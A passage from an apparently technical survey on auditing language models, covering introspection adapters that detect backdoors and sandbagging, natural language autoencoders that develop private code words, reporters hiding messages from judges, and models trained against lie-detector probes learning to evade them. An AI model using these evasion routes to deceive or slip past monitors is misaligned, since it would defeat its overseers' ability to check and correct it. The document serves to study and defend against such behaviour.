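The oracle scored about 2 on average, the same as Patchscope with steering and slightly better than chat alone. A typical description scoring 2 would be "finance". A model finetuned on *sound* financial advice could earn the same description, so an auditor could use a description like this to decide where to look, but not to determine whether anything is wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that the maximum score was effectively 2. The scale was meant for models that misbehave on many kinds of questions, and the added chat data had mostly removed that tendency. Only the Qwen model trained on financial advice still showed it clearly, in 18% of its answers to ten unrelated questions. Their argument explains the lack of 4s and 5s better than the lack of 3s, because the models still gave bad advice on the topics they were trained on. An agent that followed up "finance"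 with a question about someone's savings might have noticed a problem.

The oracle also can't distinguish a large change from a tiny one, because its input step discards the length of the difference. An auditor should therefore record that length before passing the difference to the oracle.

### Training a model to describe its own weight changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, do without a separate reader. They finetune many copies of a model $M$ in known ways to get $M_1, \dots, M_n$, and write down the correct description $y_i$ of each change. They then train one further LoRA adapter $A$ that makes any of these copies describe itself when someone asks a fixed question $q$:

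$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \log p_{M_i \oplus A}\left(y_{i,t} \mid q,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $M_i \oplus A$ is copy $i$ with the adapter attached. The weight changes affect the answer because they are part of the model that produces it. The adapter never receives them as input.

In the first experiment, each copy brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. One copy of Qwen3-8B mentioned basketball if the message began "Your SEP code is 432" and otherwise behaved normally. The adapter was trained on 4,660 such copies and tested on naming the topics of 100 others without seeing their codes. On a five-point scale of similarity to the right answer, it scored 4.76 for Qwen3-4B, while asking the copies directly scored 1.21. It did almost as well on copies whose trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

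In the second experiment, each copy was trained on 100 news stories that expanded on a single headline. An adapter trained on 8,760 copies recovered the headlines of 100 other copies with an average score of 4.22.

The adapters did very well on familiar kinds of change but didn't transfer to other kinds. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as with no adapter. Every training copy also contained a change to report, so the training included no examples where the correct answer was "nothing".

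### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B and much more varied training data. They built 682 finetuned models in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
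| Simple rules | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who puts safety first |
| Harmful habits among distractions | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence and also has harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

The adapter first learns from correct descriptions, as in Goel and colleagues' method. It then describes models held back from that stage, and a judge grades each description from 1 to 10. A second stage of training teaches the adapter to prefer descriptions graded 7 or higher to lower-graded ones, and the true description to descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage is meant to reduce invented descriptions.

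With Qwen3-14B and only the first stage, the adapter correctly described 77% of new behaviours from familiar categories, compared with under 10% without an adapter. In another experiment on Qwen3-14B, increasing the training categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct descriptions on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, a set of 56 unfamiliar models trained to hide behaviours such as loyalty to a foreign government, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

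The Llama adapter, trained on six of the eight categories, did better on AuditBench. An agent that used it alongside ordinary chat identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The agent could make ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right. This is reasonable for generating leads, but it means a successful investigation can include nine wrong guesses.

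### Confessions to things the model doesn't do

Shenoy and colleagues found a high false-positive rate. When they attached the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training set.

Shenoy and colleagues measured the problem most directly on sandbagging. Two models from an earlier auditing exercise hid their abilities so well that ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter trained on seven categories, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, one such claim raises that chance only to about 19%, because a sandbagger is about twice as likely to make it. The details were usually wrong too, because the models described the password-locked sandbagging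 in the training set. The researchers had no harmless Llama models as a control, and they accept that the adapter may have responded to some incidental similarity.

Including the harmless roles in the training mix cut the adapter's average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. The 40.5% rate may therefore be partly due to a bias towards reporting harm, which would be right for every model in AuditBench but wrong for most other models.

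*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, an outside test of a released adapter, adds to this worry. It matched the adapter's detection rate by adding a single "persona" vector to the model's activations. It also made the adapter misreport almost every time by writing the first words of its reply, even when those words were neutral. Shenoy and colleagues had found that very small adapters work fairly well, and inferred that models already hold the information and need only a small change to state it. But a change that made a model more likely to confess in general would increase both true and false reports, so a detection rate means little without the false-report rate.

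### What a useful diff contains

A description of how two models differ can be accurate and still leave out the most important difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models' replies. One uses a language model to read the replies, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. On the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman, both methods missed the assumption. They found that the finetuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken, but these differences were only side effects of the finetuning.

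A reviewer therefore needs enough detail to check a reported change and judge whether it matters. Here is an invented entry for a model finetuned on risky financial advice:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Recommends high-risk investments |
| Conditions | Questions about personal savings; no difference on cooking or travel |
| Size | 62 of 100 replies from the new version, 5 of 100 from the old |
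| Evidence | The prompts and replies, so that anyone can run them again |
| Link to the internals | 20 of 100 replies after undoing the change along the average difference |

The last row matters if the auditor wants to claim that the difference in activations *explains* the behaviour, because that claim requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues add that even if a feature for "confessing previous faults" appears only in the finetuned model, the original model might still be able to produce the same behaviour by other means.

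### Comparing two models with no relevant change

The simplest control is to compare a model with itself. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which learns a shared set of features for two models and looks for those that changed, ran this test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no spurious signs of finetuning. The test is worth doing, but it is easy for methods based on subtraction, because identical copies have the same activations. It is harder for an introspection adapter, which produces an answer whether or not there is a change to describe.

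(The same paper also reports "0% method-level false positives" on ten finetuned models. It counts a false positive whenever a method fails to find a feature that demonstrably affects behaviour, which most people would call a miss. The figure doesn't say how often the method reports changes that didn't happen.)

A better control is a pair of models with a real difference that is irrelevant to the question. The auditor finetunes the old version on ordinary data, with about as many examples as the suspect model had and in the same format, then runs the whole procedure on the result. Whoever interprets the output shouldn't know which pair is the control. The agent should make as many guesses about the control as about the suspect model, and any guess about the control that names a suspicious behaviour counts as a false report. A few controls aren't enough to show that false reports are rare,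 since even if 20 control pairs produce none, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Controls like these can expose problems that are otherwise hard to notice. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) looked for the commands of a text game, ALFWorld, in the weights of several adapters. For every adapter, most of the commands ranked first in some combination of layer, direction and sign. An auditor who examined only one adapter might have taken this as strong evidence about its training. Minder and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3 1B, where Patchscope produced many coding words at the first token even from the *original* model's activations. A grader counted these words as relevant to a planted false fact about code comments.

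### Changes that these methods miss

If a backdoor responds only to a rare phrase, ordinary text may not activate it, and averaging over thousands of texts will dilute its effect even if one of them does. Goel and colleagues' adapter could name a hidden topic without the trigger, but when they retrained it to report the trigger itself, a three-digit code, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger is inherently harder, just as it is harder to find the one password that produces a program's outputs than to see which outputs it can produce.

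A method can detect a behaviour without identifying how it works. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per attempt, their method detected the models' willingness to help with harmful requests 58% of the time, but the adapter never mentioned a cipher.

On a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit a reward model, the introspection adapter revealed 16 of 52 biases, while only two were revealed without it. Its output never included the reason behind them, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Every example used to train the adapter called for a description of a single behaviour, so its training didn't cover finding a purpose common to several.

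Subtracting one version from another removes, by design, whatever both share. If the old version already deceived its users, a perfect diff would leave the deception out. Introspection adapters don't subtract, but they have a weaker form of the same problem. For two AuditBench behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues compared adapters trained before and after the behaviour entered the model. The adapters trained before reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers, while those trained after did so in only 8% and 10%. An auditor who suspects an old problem needs an older version to compare with, or a method that works on a single model.

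## Making fabrication costly during training

Activation oracles and introspection adapters learn to give a plausible answer whether or not there is anything to report. To stop them from fabricating, training has to penalize false claims more than it rewards them.

### When inventing a claim pays

Suppose that a false claim earns the reader a reward $g$ if it slips through and costs a penalty $P$ if a check catches it, which happens with probability $q$. Leaving the claim out earns nothing. On average, inventing the claim earns $(1-q)g - qP$, so fabrication pays unless

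$$P > \frac{g(1-q)}{q}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, let $g$ be 1. If the check catches half of all false claims, any penalty above 1 is enough. If it catches only 2%, the penalty must exceed 49.

A very large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because checks also reject some true claims. If a true claim earns the same reward $g$ and the check wrongly rejects it with probability $f$, stating it loses reward on average once the penalty $P$ exceeds $g(1-f)/f$. A penalty can therefore deter false claims without deterring true ones only if the check catches false claims more often than it rejects true ones ($q > f$). With $q$ at 2% and $f$ at 1%, the penalty must lie between $49g$ and $99g$. With $f$ at 3%, any penalty large enough to deter false claims also deters true ones. A related pressure may explain why Bazzani and Mossing got vague descriptions when they rewarded accuracy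 throughout training, since a vague claim is hard to get wrong.

The value of $q$ also depends on which false claims the reader makes. A check might catch half of the false claims in a test set, but training pushes the reader towards the kinds of false claims that the check misses. The builder therefore needs the catch rate for the claims the reader makes after training, which is probably lower than the rate on the test set.

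### Early penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues hoped to discourage dishonesty without checking the answers, by using a penalty on the reporter's computation that would be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

Penalizing running time is a natural candidate, since the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But translation can get slower as the predictor grows, just as it can get longer. If the predictor's model of the world has $10^{13}$ variables, answering even a simple question may require reading a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about overcoming this objection than their earlier ones, because a training set with hard enough inference problems might still give the translator the advantage, but they did not find such a training set.

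A prize contest in early 2022 brought in 197 more proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the main ones by the counterexample that defeats them. Several would penalise a reporter for depending on many of the predictor's activations, since the simulator needs everything the camera shows and the translator may need only the part about the diamond. But it can take fewer activations to settle what a person will *believe* than what is true. Christiano and colleagues described such a case in 2021, in which a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and plans to steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. From then on, a person will certainly think the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the robber takes it. A reporter penalised for using more activations can stop there and answer "safe".

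Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to work out what a person would believe. The counterexample is a compressor that runs the human simulation itself and stores only the conclusions. This could be the most compact option, because it discards everything that means nothing to a person. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that such a compressor is computationally feasible, and thought the proposal did make things harder for a bad reporter.

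One might also reward answers that change when the predictor's state changes, because the simulator gives the same answer to any two scenes that look alike. But a reporter can earn that reward by fabricating, using the activations as a random seed to choose which of the many possible worlds that fit the footage to describe.

### Answers that help a second model

Randomly invented answers aren't useful, so a group of prize-winning proposals rewarded the reporter for useful ones. In the most common version, a second model tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guess is good. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) adopted almost the same objective four years later.

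Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for a version that resembles an NLA in other ways. Their predictor has to learn about the scene by questioning the reporter in ordinary language, and then predicts the rest of the video from the answers. If the reporter only simulated a person, its answers would leave out most of what the predictor knows, and the predictions would be worse. Reinforcement learning trains the questioner, and a set of human-labelled answers keeps the language normal, much as the warm start and the penalty on drift do for an NLA.

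The known weakness was that a reporter can hide messages to the second model in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. Entrants proposed to strip out the phrasing and to require consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center replied with a harder case, in which the reporter gives perfectly consistent answers but hides its message in details that the footage leaves open, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder could drop questions like that, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might then use its answer to this question, the most important one, as part of the code.

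Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalising long or high-entropy answers. They accepted that such simple measures would not stop hidden messages in general.

### What the reconstruction score leaves unpunished

Nobody knew in 2022 whether any of this would happen in practice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tested how much a false claim costs an NLA. The score is based on the cosine between the original activation and the rebuilt one, after subtracting the average activation. It is rescaled so that 0 is the value for a mismatched activation and 1 is a perfect match. For a claim $c$ in a description $z$, the test changes that claim alone to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measures the drop:

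$$\Delta(c) = \mathrm{score}(z) - \mathrm{score}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold. For example, if a description "mentions King Jungjong", one could substitute another king. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't penalize the verbalizer for naming the wrong king.

Descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The figure was 4.2% with the most lenient threshold and 1.6% with the strictest. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive: a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. A crude correction for that still leaves fewer than one claim in ten grounded. The editing also has to be precise. When Dingeto used a different model to write the edits, about a third of them changed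 more than the one claim, and the apparent grounding rate rose roughly sevenfold.

The score came from the gist of the description, since paraphrasing preserved 89% of the score and hiding the content words left 4%. The verbalizer may often have had nothing more specific to describe, because probes recovered particular facts from the activation only about a third as accurately as its general topic, but its descriptions included particulars anyway. If reconstruction is the only check and is affected by about 2% of claims, the builder faces the case in the illustration that requires a penalty of 49, but reconstruction training has no separate penalty to raise.

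To discourage fabrication, Dingeto rewarded grounding directly, using two training methods. The reward went up both times, but a separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Private codes

A claim can be grounded but false if the reconstructor has come to rely on the false wording. To look for such claims, Dingeto trained small models on templated stories with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and something found at the end. The activation came from a point after the object but before the activity, so it could hold the first three but not the last two. This made every claim in a description easy to check.

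In one story, Mia goes to the forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94:

| Claim in the description | Truth | Drop in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paints | Juggles (not yet in the text) | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead (not yet in the text) | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. "Market" and "mirror" work as code words between the two models. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on a set about a marketplace.

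An independent reconstructor exposes these codes. Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output and repeated the test. In slots with a code, the share of claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, true claims would have lost grounding too. Anyone building an NLA can run this check by training one extra reconstructor.

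Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out codes of this kind. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one rewriting of descriptions, such as swapping "safe" and "stolen" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

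where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The rebuilt activations are identical, so every score based on them is too, but a person now reads that the diamond is safe when it has gone. The proof doesn't show that training is likely to find such a swap. The warm start begins with ordinary English, and a good score might still go along with honest wording in the NLAs that people actually train.

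### Training the target model to stay readable

If an activation holds few specific facts, no reward for the verbalizer can make it report them truthfully. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model instead. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds small linear classifiers, or heads, that read the activation at a chosen layer and predict facts the builder has selected in advance. The model and the heads train together on

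$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\, L_{\mathrm{head}}\big(\phi,\, h_\theta,\, y\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $h_\theta$ is the activation, $y$ is the correct answer taken from the text itself, and $w$ sets how much the heads matter. The head loss rewards the model for keeping the selected facts where a linear probe can find them.

It matters that $y$ comes from outside the model. Dingeto also trained the target model to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This erased the content the reconstructions had missed, and even newly trained probes could not recover it.

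In the story experiments, RECAP raised the text-prediction loss by only 0.001 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for this loss). New verbalizers then got the name, place and object right almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. For Mia's story, the description now included "forest" and "compass", and changing either word lowered the score by more than 0.3.

RECAP did not train the verbalizer to abstain when it lacked the information to make a claim. In a test on one run, 706 of its 800 claims about events after the activation were false, compared with 698 of 800 without RECAP. These fabrications were ungrounded, so the claim-changing test can still detect them.

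The larger experiment added one head for each of 64 selected words to Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, and continued its pretraining. Each head predicted whether its word had occurred in the recent text. The comparison model had the same training without the heads.

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of new probes for the selected words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
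| Words named by a new verbalizer that really occurred | 6% | 44% |
| AUROC of a probe at telling true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after an adversary edits the descriptions | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| The same for words outside the selected set, without that adversary | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The adversary's edits inserted false words while barely lowering the reconstruction score, so anyone who trusted that score would have missed them. A probe on the activation still caught most of them with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it. The last row shows that the protection covers only the words the builder chose.

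Next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero and means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13–18%, and few developers would accept that. The 512-word version also failed at first because the heads could get a low loss by always answering "absent". Only a newly trained probe showed that nothing had become readable, so developers shouldn't judge RECAP by its own heads.

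The verbalizer still named more wrong words than right ones, and signs of private codes remained. Rewarding it directly for truth didn't help. A new probe that recovered as many of the words as the verbalizer was right about 80% of the time. This makes RECAP an odd remedy for fabrication in free text, because the builder has to select the facts in advance, and once they are readable, a probe reports them better than the verbalizer. RECAP's main use is to ensure that a verbalizer's claims about those facts can be checked. On Pythia, the probe flagged 93% of the false claims it was tested on, and 87% of its flags were right. By the cost condition, a check that good would need a penalty of less than a tenth of the gain, though Dingeto used the probe only to monitor the verbalizer, not to train it.

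### Keeping probes current

Any check that relies on a probe goes stale if the target model keeps training. In Dingeto's story models, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, but the model had moved it. A probe trained on the old activations could be rescued with a map

$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + b$$

fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations from the two versions on the same text. This takes no labels, and it restored the probe's accuracy in all nine cases. Rotating the new activations recovered only about half of the loss, so $A$ has to be able to stretch the space as well.

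Later finetuning can erase the readability that RECAP creates. When Dingeto finetuned the Pythia model on ordinary text without the heads, most of the advantage disappeared within 250 steps, and even newly trained probes could not recover it. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of the advantage. A developer who relies on RECAP therefore has to keep using it through every later round of training.

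### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, and they looked for the cause in the reward. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and that the true one is (1, 0). A description that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of the remaining two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't reduce the reconstructor's expected squared error. It therefore earns no extra reward, even though it is correct and informative.

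Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The noisy copy is

$$x_\lambda = a\,h + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda = \log(a^2/b^2)$ says how much of the signal survives. The reconstructor predicts the noise as $\hat\varepsilon$, and the verbalizer's reward is higher when that prediction is better across many noise levels:

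$$R(h,z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \left\lVert \varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z)\right\rVert^2 d\lambda$$

If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" now settles the matter, so the description earns its reward.

A language model judged each claim against the text that the target model had read. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

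| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour. Changing only the reward produced a real improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA adds no penalty for false claims, and Lek and colleagues say that false wording can still earn reward if it helps predict the activation. In their measure, the judge sees only the text up to the activation, so it may count an accurate claim about what the model is about to do as unsupported.

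### Can an overseer reject a rival account?

A description might help an overseer tell what is going on even if it is full of small errors. Denamganaï tested this with short accounts of real conversations, pairing each true account with up to eight fluent versions that changed one or two of its claims, such as turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A language model read the NLA's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the description supported.

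Some rivals look wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the conversation. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The score here is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation gained 92–100%. The setup partly accounts for that high gain, because a model reading the conversation had approved the rivals beforehand, but the gap between this judge and the others is far too large for that to explain.

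The judge could usually identify which conversation a description came from, scoring 0.857 for Qwen. Reconstruction training rewards roughly this ability and never requires a description to rule out a false account. Private codes explain little of the failure. When the true account kept its original wording, Gemma's own reconstructor read Gemma's descriptions better than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests a shared convention. But Qwen's pair showed no such advantage and was no better at telling true accounts from false ones.

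Some of the details may not have been in the activation, because a linear probe did poorly on the same accounts once they were reworded. Another experiment makes missing information a less convincing explanation. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without it, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them improved by at most 8%.

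The test could become a training penalty. If $s(c, z)$ is the support that a judge finds for account $c$ in description $z$, with $c_0$ the true account and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ its rivals, a suitable loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - s(c_0, z) + \max_{k} s(c_k, z)\right)$$

The loss is zero only when the true account outscores every rival by at least the margin $\gamma$. The verbalizer would not see the rivals, so it would have to write descriptions that exclude false accounts in general. Denamganaï defines a loss of this form but measured only readers that other researchers had already trained. Using the loss would also require accounts known to be true or false, which are easy to get for the content of a conversation but hard to get for a hidden motive.

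### Critics and debating opponents

A critic could raise the chance of catching a false claim by choosing what to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a description contains ten claims, one of them false, and the builder can check only one. A random choice finds the false claim 10% of the time, so the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain from fabricating. If a critic picks the false claim 80% of the time, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of the gain. Training the critic alongside the reader would let it adapt to whatever kind of false claim currently increases the reader's reward.

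Debate works on a similar principle. Two readers describe the same activation, each attacks the other's claims, and a judge rewards the more convincing reader. Many entrants to the 2022 contest proposed debate or other AI assistance for the human judges. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter could learn to predict what the judges would conclude with that help. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or it might answer every question correctly, but nobody had an argument for either possibility.

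The critic's usefulness also depends on what it learns to detect. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested a penalty for questions and answers that don't resemble human ones, in the style of a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to spot another's output. This would discourage garbled text but not the use of "market" in place of "forest", since the result is still ordinary English.

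The closest experiments so far are Bazzani and Mossing's reward for accurate claims and Bauer and colleagues' reinforcement learning on their activation oracle. Both used a fixed judge instead of a critic that was also learning, so the case for adversarial training of activation readers is supported by argument but not yet by direct experiments. The main obstacle is probably the judge, as it was for Bauer and colleagues. A critic can flag the claim "the model suspects a test", but if nobody can find out whether the claim is true, the chance of catching a fabrication is zero however good the critic is.

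### Training the target model on a probe's verdict

A developer might also use a probe to penalise the target model for lying, but training then changes the model that the probe is supposed to monitor. Cundy and Gleave tried this approach in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using the paired truthful and deceptive replies in DolusChat.

The researchers imagined cheap raters, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive raters, who always spot one. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, with correct labels, and ran it over the rest. If the probe flagged a reply, an expensive rater reviewed it. A truthful reply scored 1, a lie that the probe missed scored 2, and a lie that it caught scored −1. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simulated preferences based on these scores.

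Compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains 1 and a detected lie loses 2, so lying should lower the model's expected reward once the probe catches more than a third of lies. But with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on its own replies, the trained model still lied in more than 85% of its replies unless the probe caught at least 70–75% of the lies in the data. It lied 93% of the time with a probe that caught 57% of them, and 8% of the time with one that caught 95%.

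The catch rate in the condition has to apply to the lies that the trained model tells, which were not the lies in the dataset. GRPO gave the model direct feedback on which of its own replies earned a high reward, so it could learn to produce lies that the probe rarely caught. With DPO, which learns only from a fixed set of paired replies, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic catch rates and rose gradually as the probe got worse.

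Keeping the model close to an honest starting model also reduced deception. GRPO, like NLA training, includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, since recent recipes for training reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

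Letting the probe flag 1% of truthful replies instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to about 91%. In this setup, a false alarm leads only to a review, because the expensive rater recognises that the reply is truthful and the reply keeps its reward. A developer who automatically penalised every flagged reply would push the model away from some true statements.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe that catches more than 90% of lies on the relevant data, choosing a training method that doesn't explore, keeping the trained model very close to an honest one, and running a separate monitor that isn't used in training. In one of their dishonest models, many of the lies scored too low to be flagged during training but still well above honest replies, so a stricter monitor could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

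Their results come from one dataset, in which every lie contradicts something in the prompt, and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The probe also read the activations of the original model throughout, not the model being trained. Several studies cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) report that training can produce models that defeat probes. A developer who uses a probe's output as a reward should therefore expect the probe to work less well after training than its earlier test scores suggest, and should test it again on labelled replies from the trained model.

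## Choosing a size and form that can be audited

A developer who relies on a reader may have to convince people who did not build it, such as a regulator or another company's safety team. How much these people can check for themselves depends on the reader's size and form.

### What an outsider should be able to do

A reader is auditable to the extent that an outsider can do five things with it:

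1. Inspect its parameters. The individual weights of a linear probe have no fixed meaning, but an outsider can compare the whole list with other directions, such as a probe for negation.
2. Reproduce its output. The same activation should give the same result on the outsider's computer. Ideally, the outsider can also retrain the reader and get the same weights. This works for the difference of means, and for logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, because each has exactly one solution for a given training set.
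3. Trace its output to evidence, such as a passage of text.
4. Bound what it could have computed itself. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an answer came from the target model or from the reader.
5. Test it exhaustively on a stated question. Nobody can try every text, but an outsider can list the kinds of cases that the question covers and test each one.

A linear probe does well on most of this list because its score is a sum. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the score splits into one term for each part of each layer:

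$$w^\top h_\ell + b = b + w^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(w^\top \mathrm{Attn}_k + w^\top \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from the model's components. If most of a high score comes from attention in layer 12, an outside auditor can look up which earlier tokens that layer drew on. If two activations differ by $\Delta$, their scores differ by $w^\top\Delta$, which is never more than $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$, even for activations nobody has tested. The score of a probe with a hidden layer can't be split into such a simple sum, because the effect of each term depends on the others.

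### When the reader works out the answer itself

In the earlier example, a model mistakenly writes 6,639 on an invoice as the sum of 3,482 and 2,157. A large reader could recover the two numbers from the activations, add them correctly and report the right total. An auditor might then accuse the model of lying when it had only made an arithmetic error.

Even two hidden units can do some of this work. Suppose that the first entry of an activation is 1 if a city is in France and −1 if it isn't, that the second is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and that the target model has not combined the two. A probe can compute $\max(0, a+b) + \max(0, -a-b)$ from the entries $a$ and $b$:

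| Statement | Activation | True? | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | Yes | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) | No | 0 |
| Rome is in France | (−1, 1) | No | 0 |
| Rome is not in France | (−1, −1) | Yes | 2 |

The probe is always right, but it computes the truth of the statement itself rather than reading it from the activation. No linear probe could do this, because any linear scores for the two true statements add up to the same total as those for the two false ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

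### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. ELMo was not trained on these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

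| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, so choosing a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity, which is the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one.

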